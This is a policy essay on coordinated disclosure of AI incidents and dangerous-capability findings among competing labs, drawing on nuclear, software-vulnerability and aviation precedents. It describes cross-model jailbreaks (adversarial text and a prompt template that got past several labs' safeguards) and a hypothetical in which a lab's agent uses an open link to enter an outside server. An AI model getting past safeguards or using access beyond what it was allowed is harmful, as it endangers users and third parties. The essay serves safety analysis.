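Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an intermediary of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The labs' version would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan.

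Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July 2026. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering its own version that month.

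Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch their safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Reports in late September gave no details of the group's enforcement powers.

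Without a government behind it, the authority would resemble FINRA only loosely. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. But an AI lab could decline to join the new authority, or leave after an embarrassing alert.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Gomez has a commercial interest as a smaller competitor, but his complaint applies directly to warnings. If only three companies belong to the group that shares warnings, the others may not hear about a danger until it is public, and they may still have to follow standards that the three wrote.

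The authority's incident rules could matter more than its launch date. Requiring members to report incidents to the authority would only create another archive unless the rules also set a deadline for warning every lab at risk, including labs that haven't joined.

### What nuclear operators built after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor urged their employer to warn other plants, but it had not done so by March 28, 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake with a reactor near full power, and about half the core melted.

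American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. In 1980 it began collecting reports of unusual events from every plant. Its engineers pick out the important ones, look for common causes and send recommendations to all operators. Inspectors then check whether each plant has acted on the recommendations.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews each US nuclear plant about every two years. Its teams, which include people on loan from other utilities, spend around two weeks observing and interviewing the plant's staff. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the report confidential. But utility chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed annual meeting, which is uncomfortable for those whose plants rank near the bottom.

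Utilities also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner share the cost of a major accident at any plant, and an owner can owe more than $150 million per reactor. This mutual exposure fits the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Shared blame might lead Lab A to warn its rivals, but reactor owners also have a direct financial stake in each other's safety.

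American reactors averaged about seven emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the end of the 1990s. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the 2000s. INPO was only partly responsible for these improvements, because the federal regulator also became stricter and operators gained experience. Davis and Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that some of the later gain came from changes in ownership and electricity markets.

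Peer pressure alone wasn't always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a blunt letter blaming the company's senior management, and the company's top executives soon left. Reviews can also miss things. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid.

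An obvious objection to the comparison with nuclear power is that most utilities don't compete for the same customers. A utility in Georgia loses nothing when one in Ohio learns to maintain its valves better. Some reactors have sold power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and INPO, the industry's safety organization, survived that change, but power companies don't compete on the quality of their electricity. AI companies compete mainly on how capable their models are, and learning an elicitation method may help a rival make its model more capable.

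In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a safety institute similar to INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies' worries about proprietary information could make one harder to establish. Drilling companies compete through technology, as AI labs do.

INPO is therefore a much better model for sharing incidents than for sharing evaluation results. Every developer wants to know about a faulty connection in a test network, just as every nuclear plant operator wants to know about a stuck valve, and neither fault has commercial value.

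### The evaluation case

Suppose an evaluator or government institute already tests both Lab A's and Lab B's models before release. Lab A gives this intermediary the new elicitation method, and the intermediary confirms the jump in score from 38 to 64. It then updates its standard biology test and runs it on every model it can reach, including Lab B's. At about $2,000 a model, testing a dozen would cost $24,000, which CAISSI could afford even on its limited budget.

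If Lab B's model crosses the threshold, Lab B gets a result about its own product. It doesn't have to trust Lab A or even know that Lab A was involved. As far as Lab B can tell, the intermediary might have found the method itself, or another lab might have sent it. Because the intermediary runs the new test on every lab's model, the timing reveals less than a letter to Lab B would.

The idea will probably still leak to Lab B. As with a clean team's test, Lab B would have to promise not to read the logs, though secure hardware could make that promise easier to trust. Lab B will also want to know what went wrong, and it can't design good safeguards without knowing something about the attack.

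Six weeks should be enough if the intermediary already has access to both models, but negotiating access could easily take Lab B's lawyers that long. The arrangement therefore depends on the labs signing agreements before anyone finds a dangerous capability. Those agreements would need to let the intermediary use one lab's test method on another lab's model.

### When the go-between becomes the problem

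An intermediary can lead rivals into an antitrust violation. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer wanted toy makers to stop selling popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. No toy maker wanted to go first, so the retailer relayed each one's promise to stop if the others did. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that the toy makers had conspired with each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the retailer as the hub and the toy makers as the spokes. The understanding among the toy makers, known as the rim, made it a single conspiracy rather than a set of separate deals.

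An intermediary that advises Lab B to repeat a biology test creates no such understanding. But if it tells Lab B that Lab A will postpone its launch as long as Lab B does too, it acts much as the retailer did. It should refuse to carry messages about launches and should keep each lab's reply to an alert private. FINRA has some protection from antitrust suits because a federal agency supervises its rules. The labs' proposed authority couldn't count on similar protection without government oversight.

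People on loan from the labs could also abuse the intermediary's reputation. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at one of Hydrolevel's competitors sat on a committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He helped draft both a question to the society and the answer, which implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The competitor's sales staff showed the answer to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. If an alert delays Lab B's launch, Lab B will want to know who wrote it, and the intermediary should be able to say that no competitor's employee did.

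An evaluator that embarrasses a lab may lose access to its next model, and an authority funded by its members' fees may prefer to issue mild alerts. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety organization, also depends on its members, but utilities can't easily leave, and a federal regulator can close a plant that ignores INPO. A levy fixed for several years would help, because a lab couldn't cut its contribution after a bad report.

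Labs may worry that a journalist or competitor will get their reports through a public-records request. INPO faced this problem when a campaign group requested copies of event reports it had given to the federal nuclear regulator in confidence. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the agency keep them secret because companies had supplied the information voluntarily and didn't normally publish it. In 2019 the Supreme Court also read the exemption for confidential business information broadly. These rulings make public-records requests a fairly small risk in the United States, but a court can still order a lab to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit.

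Theft is a bigger worry. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but regulations had required the plants to put it all in one place. A store of every lab's best methods for getting models to show dangerous biology skills would attract spies and terrorists. The intermediary should delete what it no longer needs and keep the most dangerous methods offline. It could also leave raw transcripts at the labs and send staff to read them there.

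Labs outside the United States have little reason to trust an American intermediary. DeepSeek won't send a biology finding to an agency whose staff report informally to the White House, and American labs wouldn't send theirs to Beijing. Some dangers also won't come from large labs at all. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to argue for independent reporting well beyond frontier developers.

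In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with regional centers in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. A Soviet plant could deal with the Moscow center and an American plant with the Atlanta center, and the centers exchanged the lessons. AI labs could probably share findings about open links and faulty monitors the same way. Biology findings would be much harder to exchange, because a method that exposes a model's dangerous skills in Lab B's test can also help a government that wants to use those skills.

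## Can dangerous capabilities be disclosed the way software flaws are?

Software companies have a routine for warning each other about security flaws, and Lab A could use it with few changes to share its news about the contractor. The routine fits the biology finding less well. It normally ends when users install a fix and the public learns the details, but nobody can install a fix for what a model knows about biology, and publishing the details would help people misuse that knowledge. Labs could still handle part of the finding this way, because Lab A also discovered a fault in a common test, which labs can repair.

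### From the finder to the public

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the affected makers privately, and the details become public once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Finders often turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University when they can't reach a maker or when the flaw affects many makers.

1. The finder sends a report. CERT/CC checks it and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.
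2. CERT/CC contacts the maker and plans to publish after an embargo, typically 45 days from the first attempt at contact. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret.
3. The maker develops and tests a fix. If possible, companies that build the faulty part into their own products get the fix privately before the public does.
4. The maker or CERT/CC gives the flaw a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.
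5. The maker and the finder comment on a draft of the announcement, usually a week or two ahead.
6. On the agreed date, they publish the flaw and the fix.

Publication deadlines give software makers a reason to act on reports they would prefer to ignore. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing an industry standard. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days.

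Disclosing software flaws works well when one finder reports to one maker. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the Senate that this was largely a solved problem, but that disclosure involving many makers was not (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

A flaw can affect many makers through what CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls a vertical or horizontal supply chain. In a vertical chain, many products contain the same faulty part, so the part's maker fixes it once and the other companies pass the fix on. In a horizontal chain, several makers have built the same weakness into their own products, and each has to devise its own fix. The contractor's open link is a vertical problem, because the contractor can close it for every lab. The biology finding is horizontal, because each lab has to repeat its own test and strengthen its own safeguards.

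The main guide to the harder cases, which involve many makers, is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. It advises makers to find out in advance who their peers are, negotiate timelines early and use a coordinator if they need help reaching everyone. Sharing groups could expel members who leak. FIRST also acknowledges that some makers withhold information about a flaw from their peers because they think doing so gives them a competitive advantage.

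Poor communication between peers can leave a known weakness unfixed for years. In 1999 a developer protected his program for looking up internet addresses against a weakness in the underlying protocol. People discussed the protection on public mailing lists, but many other developers didn't adopt it until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack.

FIRST's guidelines also cover flaws in products that nobody uses yet. The maker can normally just fix such a flaw, unless a similar product may have it too. That exception fits Lab A's unreleased model well.

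### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017, Project Zero told Intel about flaws in its processors that later became known as Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. This early work leaves traces in the chip's fast memory, and an attacker's program could use those traces to work out another program's passwords or encryption keys. Cloud companies were particularly exposed because their customers' programs run side by side on the same machines.

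The response required direct competitors to cooperate, including the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm. Project Zero consulted the affected companies and then set an embargo until January 9, 2018, longer than its usual 90 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. The news spread slowly. The entries for August to October come from a Linux maintainer's slides for Kernel Recipes (2019), a developers' conference.

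| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel and other affected makers |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other companies that distribute the Linux operating system |
| October | Some of the developers who maintain Linux itself, and only in part |
| Late December | Developers of the BSD family of free operating systems |
| January 3, 2018 | The public, including many smaller cloud companies, CERT/CC and the US government's computer emergency team |

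The embargo held for about six months and broke six days early. Linux developers do much of their work in public, and *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) describes how that gave the secret away. The developers had a plausible cover story for the Meltdown fix. But the fix slowed computers down, and outsiders concluded that something was badly wrong when Linus Torvalds, who leads the project and usually blocks such changes, let it through.

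Many of the people Intel had left out were furious. According to eWeek, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had dealt separately with each Linux company, never told Oracle and wouldn't let the developers talk to each other. Small cloud companies heard the news when the public did. One of them, Divio, had to make its customers' websites read-only. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the discussion that Edge reports, pointed out that warning only the largest cloud companies puts the others at a competitive disadvantage.

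The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) reports that the US government also learned of the flaws from the public announcement, although Intel had already told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* reports that security researchers said there was no evidence that anyone had misused the information. Intel (2018) replied in a letter to Congress that before the leak it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that it had planned to brief governments before January 9. Microsoft's existing program warns governments five days before publication, which would have been a day too late.

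The early leak caught many organizations unprepared, and some of the fixes did damage. One Windows update let any user take complete control of the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting.

Manion still judged the process reasonably successful, though he thought the companies had put too much weight on secrecy. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who worked on the Linux fixes, thought the embargo had gone fairly well and that the problem was the notifications. He said that if the secret had come out in July, users would have waited months for any fix. When another chip flaw, L1TF, followed in 2018, Intel told the Linux developers earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other. One developer described that experience as far better in Ksummit-discuss' *Handling of embargoed security issues*.

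Direct competitors can therefore keep a dangerous secret for half a year while they work on fixes. But the case is weaker evidence on whether a company will volunteer a finding to a competitor. Google gave the warning, and it had good reason to want Intel's processors fixed because it buys them. Lab A would be warning a competitor it would like to see delayed.

### Three proposals for AI

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts the procedure for disclosing software flaws to AI capabilities that could cause serious harm but may also have defensive uses. Reports would pass through three groups.

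- Finders discover the capability. They may be developers, evaluators under contract, independent researchers or government testers.
- A coordinator, preferably a government office, receives the reports, judges how serious they are and passes them on.
- Defenders reduce the danger. They include government agencies, AI companies, and businesses such as those that make DNA to order.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. The proposal estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff, handling between 100 and 1,000 reports, would cost about $8 million a year. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one of them matters.

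The proposed flow would get Lab A's finding to the government much more reliably than to Lab B. The coordinator's main job is to choose the right government agency, and although AI companies are on the list of defenders, O'Brien and colleagues mostly want them to handle dangers in their own models. Their interviewees also warned that a test designed for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's, so Lab B might need help from Lab A's engineers to repeat the biology test properly.

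*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives more attention to competitors. Under its plan, only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models and where it plans to use them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive them, and could put down a deposit that it would get back gradually by taking part in good faith. Other companies could receive reports without the sender's name, but the government would know who sent them.

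Lab A's elicitation method fits both categories. In their biology example, Kolt and colleagues would let other developers see the tools and extra training that a company used in its risk tests. But they would let only governments see a description of how a company improves a model's biological abilities or has it use specialized biology tools. Lab A's search tool fits both descriptions. Kolt and colleagues accept that the categories overlap and don't give a precise rule for separating them, so Lab A's lawyers would probably choose the stricter reading.

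The contribution rule can also make people less safe. It gives labs a reason to join and stops them from collecting others' findings without sharing their own. But a lab that has contributed nothing may have the most dangerous model, and withholding a warning from it puts the people that model could harm at risk. An exception for urgent warnings seems worthwhile, even though it would slightly weaken the incentive to contribute.

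*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses flaws that outsiders find in AI systems. It proposes a standard reporting form, disclosure programs with a safe harbor (legal protection for researchers who follow the rules), and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every company it may affect. A researcher who found a way around several models' safeguards could then file one report instead of looking for the right contact at each company.

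Governments and labs have adopted only parts of this approach. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to build on a 2023 executive order that made developers report some test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, signed two months later, gives its six members a way to share jailbreaks, which the Forum classes as vulnerabilities. Developers also pay outsiders to report flaws. But no American office is responsible for receiving a report like Lab A's and warning every lab with a similar model.

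### Does one company's flaw affect the others?

A finder can report a jailbreak to a single company if it works only on that company's model. If it works on most models, a coordinator has to tell every affected developer, because leaving one out leaves its users exposed, and one company's announcement can show attackers how to get past the others' safeguards.

Jailbreaks that work on one developer's model often work on others', though unevenly. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety used freely available models to construct text that broke those models' safeguards. When they tried the same approach on commercial models, it worked for about two-thirds of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. In 2025 the security firm HiddenLayer reported a prompt template that, with little alteration, got past the safeguards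 of leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers. Developers have since replaced all of these models and added more defenses, so the old success rates don't reliably indicate current ones.

Similar training probably explains much of the carry-over of flaws from one developer's model to another's. Developers train their models on overlapping material and teach them to refuse in similar ways. But a flaw in a separate filter that checks a model's answers may affect only one developer, because developers build those filters differently.

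A coordinator can try the jailbreak on each company's public model and tell the companies whose models fail, without asking any of them for secrets. It would have to warn developers of unreleased models without testing those models first. Lab A's method would probably work on more models than a jailbreak would, because it relies on a search tool and an instruction to check one's work, not on a quirk of a particular model.

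### Flaws that AI finds in other people's software

Anthropic's Mythos model has been the biggest test of coordinated disclosure so far. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 companies early access to the model through Project Glasswing. Participants, including Google and Microsoft, use it to look for flaws in software that they and others depend on. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, and that software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws it had found.

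O'Brien and colleagues had imagined a similar case two years earlier, in which a developer discovers before release that its model is alarmingly good at attacking infrastructure and tells a government coordinator. Government agencies check the result, then use the model to find and fix the weak points. When a hostile country builds a comparable model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. The main difference in 2026 was that Anthropic ran the program itself. A company that chooses who gets an early warning can face the same complaint that small cloud companies made about Intel.

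These are ordinary software flaws with makers who can fix them, so the usual procedure applies, but their number makes it hard to follow. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings can't deal with fifty serious reports in 45 days, and CERT/CC already turns down valid cases when it is short of staff.

AI may also make embargoes less useful. CERT/CC says documented cases of two people independently finding the same flaw are relatively rare. Such cases will probably become much more common as several labs, and eventually attackers, use similar models to search the same code. Keeping a flaw secret would then protect users for a shorter time, and software makers would have to fix it faster.

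In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about flaws that advanced models find, partly to avoid duplicating work. The group includes developers of open-source models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), but officials did not name them. The group and Project Glasswing will show whether competing labs can pass on urgent findings quickly. Both deal with findings that are easier to share than Lab A's, because a lab can report a hole in a bank's software without revealing much about how it built its model, whereas Lab A would be revealing a technique.

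### What if there is nothing to patch?

The most serious objection to treating dangerous capabilities like software flaws is that a capability has no patch. A software maker can correct a faulty line of code without changing the rest of the product, but removing a model's dangerous knowledge of biology may also make it worse at legitimate research. If the model is open, people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies. An embargo on such a finding therefore has no obvious end. Other developers and the public remain unaware of the danger if the labs never publish, but publishing may teach somebody how to use the capability.

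Delay still helps if people use the time well. A lab that controls access to its model can add filters, watch for suspicious requests and limit advanced biology help to customers whose identity it has checked. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders more carefully. Labs can also repair their tests. In the evaluation case, this is the most urgent job and takes days rather than months. This argument for delay is much weaker for a model whose weights are already public, so a warning does the most good before release.

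The speed at which capabilities spread suggests roughly how long an embargo should last. If foreign models catch up in four to six months, as Meserole estimated, many more developers will by then have models on which the same method works, and some may discover it on their own. A coordinator could therefore review the embargo after about four months instead of fixing a date for full publication. It might then warn more developers in general terms while still withholding the prompts and the dangerous answers.

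Dropping the publication date removes the threat that makes software companies act. If Lab B knows that the finding will stay secret forever, it can ignore the finding. A notice without technical details would restore some of the pressure. FIRST describes how software makers sometimes announce that a serious flaw exists and when the fix will arrive, without hinting at how to exploit it. In 2016 the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, gave five days' notice of this kind. After a few weeks, a coordinator could announce that a common biology test misses a danger and name the developers that have confirmed reproducing the finding, and journalists and customers would soon ask the other developers why they hadn't.

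A long embargo can also fail without anyone noticing. A draft from a working group convened by NTIA (2015), a US telecommunications policy agency, ranks a silent leak as worse than a public one because the companies still believe the secret is safe. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer at the discussion that Edge covered, thought governments monitoring the companies' communications had probably learned of the chip flaws as soon as the companies did. Biology methods would attract the same attention, so a coordinator should send each lab only what it needs to repeat the test.

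### The two cases

| | Incident case | Evaluation case |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The contractor, and the owner of the server with the weak password | Every lab that relies on the old test |
| The fix | Close the link; change the password | Repeat the test with better tools, then strengthen safeguards if necessary |
| The embargo | Hours | A few weeks for the general warning, and no fixed end for the full method |
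| What becomes public | The cause and the remedy, without the server owner's name | That the old test misses a danger |

Coordinated disclosure suits the incident case well, because the contractor can close the link and warn its other customers. If the contractor doesn't answer, a coordinator can warn those customers directly, provided Lab A or someone else knows who they are. There is little reason to wait the usual 45 days, since an agent has already used the opening.

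Lab A gets little legal protection from any of this. FIRST urges companies not to threaten people who report flaws, and many disclosure programs promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. But the owner of the server that Lab A's agent entered never agreed to such rules.

In the evaluation case, the warning is unusually easy to check. Lab B can add a search tool and self-checking to its own test and see whether the score jumps, so it doesn't have to trust Lab A or the coordinator. But Lab B still learns the idea behind the method, as it would from a clean team.

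The usual 45-day embargo is too long here because Lab B launches in 42 days, so the public would learn of the weak test three days after the model went on sale. The coordinator should warn Lab B in the first week and publish its short notice by the fourth week. The labs can agree on the date of that notice, but for antitrust reasons they shouldn't discuss their launch dates.

Lab A has little reason to start the procedure. The people who report software flaws are often outsiders, who can earn money and a reputation by doing so and lose nothing if the maker's competitors hear too. Lab A would be helping its competitors. An independent researcher who found the same method would have no such conflict, so labs could get more warnings by letting more outsiders test their models. They would also have to let those outsiders share what they find. When OpenAI offered a reward in 2025 for defeating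 its biology safeguards, entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If such agreements made an exception for reports to a coordinator, a finder could warn the other labs without publishing anything.

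## What does aviation's near-miss reporting show?

People who work in American aviation now usually file more than 10,000 reports of mistakes and hazards a month, many of them about themselves. Filing a report can protect them from punishment, and the reports go to an agency that cannot punish anyone. Competing airlines also pool safety data through a neutral holder. Lab A could use a similar system to share its news about the contractor, although there are too few frontier AI companies for a sender to stay anonymous for long. Companies could share much less of the biology finding this way. Such a system can also fail. Before a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, several databases held evidence of the danger, but nobody moved the helicopter route that created it.

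The American system has several layers.

| Layer | Who supplies the information | Who holds it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Anyone in aviation, but mostly pilots | NASA | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | An airline's employees | The airline, which shares reports with the regulator | Corrections at that airline |
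| Flight-data monitoring | Recorders on the aircraft | The airline | Patterns that no pilot may have noticed |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Airlines, other operators and the government | MITRE, a nonprofit research organization | Studies and industry averages |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) | ASIAS and accident investigators | A joint group from industry and government | Safety improvements that its members agree to make |

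### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

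The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. It soon asked NASA to run the program because it recognized that pilots wouldn't trust an agency that could also punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no enforcement role. The program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976, and the FAA still helps pay for it.

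### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle each report.

1. A pilot sends a report online or by mail. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and address.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they combine reports about the same event.
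3. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without the pilot's name, to whoever is able to fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait to land. Two official charts showed the loop going in different directions. The FAA confirmed the error and promised corrected charts by October.
4. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up details.
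5. The staff return the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and erase the identifying details from their own records.
6. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

After the fifth step, NASA no longer has the pilot's name, so it can't ask further questions, but it also can't leak the name or hand it over to a court.

A pilot who has broken a rule can use the strip to avoid a fine or a suspended license if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, though the FAA may still record it. To qualify, the pilot must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found another one by the same pilot in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify.

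In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported himself. He thought a controller had cleared him into restricted airspace, but the controller had told him to stay out, and another radio call had drowned out part of the instruction. Nothing happened, but the next pilot to mishear the same words might encounter another aircraft.

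ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000, though February 2026 was quieter, with 8,846 reports and 36 alerts. NASA counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Most of the work is therefore reading reports that don't lead to an alert. When a report does lead to one, NASA can't order anyone to act on it.

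### How competing airlines pool their data

Airlines also run their own programs. Under ASAP, employees report their own violations to both the airline and the FAA without facing legal or disciplinary action. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in a year, even though its program serves small charter operators. In flight-data monitoring, which the industry calls FOQA, the airline downloads data from its aircraft and looks for signs of trouble, such as unstable approaches. This method doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or memory.

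One airline sees only its own flights, so in October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched ASIAS to combine the data. Seven airlines signed up at first, and ASIAS now has more than 220 operators. The rules deal with most of the fears that would stop a competitor from joining:

- Airlines remove the names of the company and the crew before they send anything.
- MITRE holds the data under a written agreement with each participant.
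- A board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives must approve each study.
- Nobody may use the confidential data to judge an individual contributor's safety or performance, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.
- An airline can compare itself with the industry average but not with a named competitor.

The FAA also keeps the confidential data from its own inspectors. This helps persuade airlines to take part, but it deprives inspectors of useful information. In a survey for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew the system said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. Inspectors who knew that other airlines were having trouble with a procedure could check for the same problem at the airlines they supervised.

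Pooling data has led to some specific fixes. One early study looked at cockpit alarms in Northern California that falsely or unnecessarily warned crews they were about to hit the ground. Analysts then used the findings to locate other places with the same problem. In Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off each other's collision alarms. ASIAS helped assess the risk, and in 2022, after a decade of work, the airport began using an approach path that keeps the aircraft farther apart.

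### How much safer did sharing make flying?

CAST, the group that turns findings into agreed improvements, began in 1997, after two crashes killed 340 people the previous year. It aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years, and in 2007 it reported a fall of 83%. That fall doesn't by itself prove that sharing near misses works, though people who want an aviation-style system for AI could easily take it as proof.

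The pooled data in ASIAS can't have produced the fall, because ASIAS began in the same season that CAST announced its result. ASRS had already been running for two decades when the ten-year period began. During that period CAST worked mainly from investigations of past accidents, which didn't require airlines to reveal secrets. MITRE (2021) says only that programs like CAST "contributed to" the fall, along with regulation and other causes. For example, the FAA required airlines to install better terrain warning equipment in those years.

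Later claims are harder to test because fatal crashes had become rare. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* credits ASIAS with much of the American safety record, but the article comes from MITRE, which runs the system. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents its reports have prevented. The individual repairs are better evidence because each can be traced from the data to the change. They show that sharing reveals real hazards, but not how many lives it saves.

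### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter flying along the Potomac River collided with a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then reviewed the records.

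| Record | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tracking of aircraft positions | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 times when an airplane and a helicopter came within about a mile of each other sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| The closest of those events | Same period | 85 times when they were less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters |
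| Radar data for two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |

The two counts of 85 match by coincidence. The first two rows come from the NTSB's early count, which Michigan Public (2025) reported. The NTSB also counted 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings in the same period, so there was one close encounter for every 62 takeoffs and landings. The other counts come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the testimony of the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026).

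Most of the objective data went unused. ASIAS had access to the tracking and alarm data but didn't actively monitor them before the crash. The FAA's automatic system for identifying risky events produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers didn't classify any of them as a near collision, because they mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule.

Some people at the airport had understood the danger for years. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers formed a working group and proposed moving or removing part of the helicopter route, which could leave as little as 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing airplane. Their managers didn't adopt the proposal, and members recalled getting no explanation. The controllers then asked to mark dangerous spots on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because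 it used the word "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

The warnings also didn't reach the helicopter pilots. The Army took no part in ASIAS, and the pilots in its brigade had filed no reports of near collisions. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. Homendy also says some FAA staff feared retaliation, including a safety specialist who would speak to investigators only after she retired.

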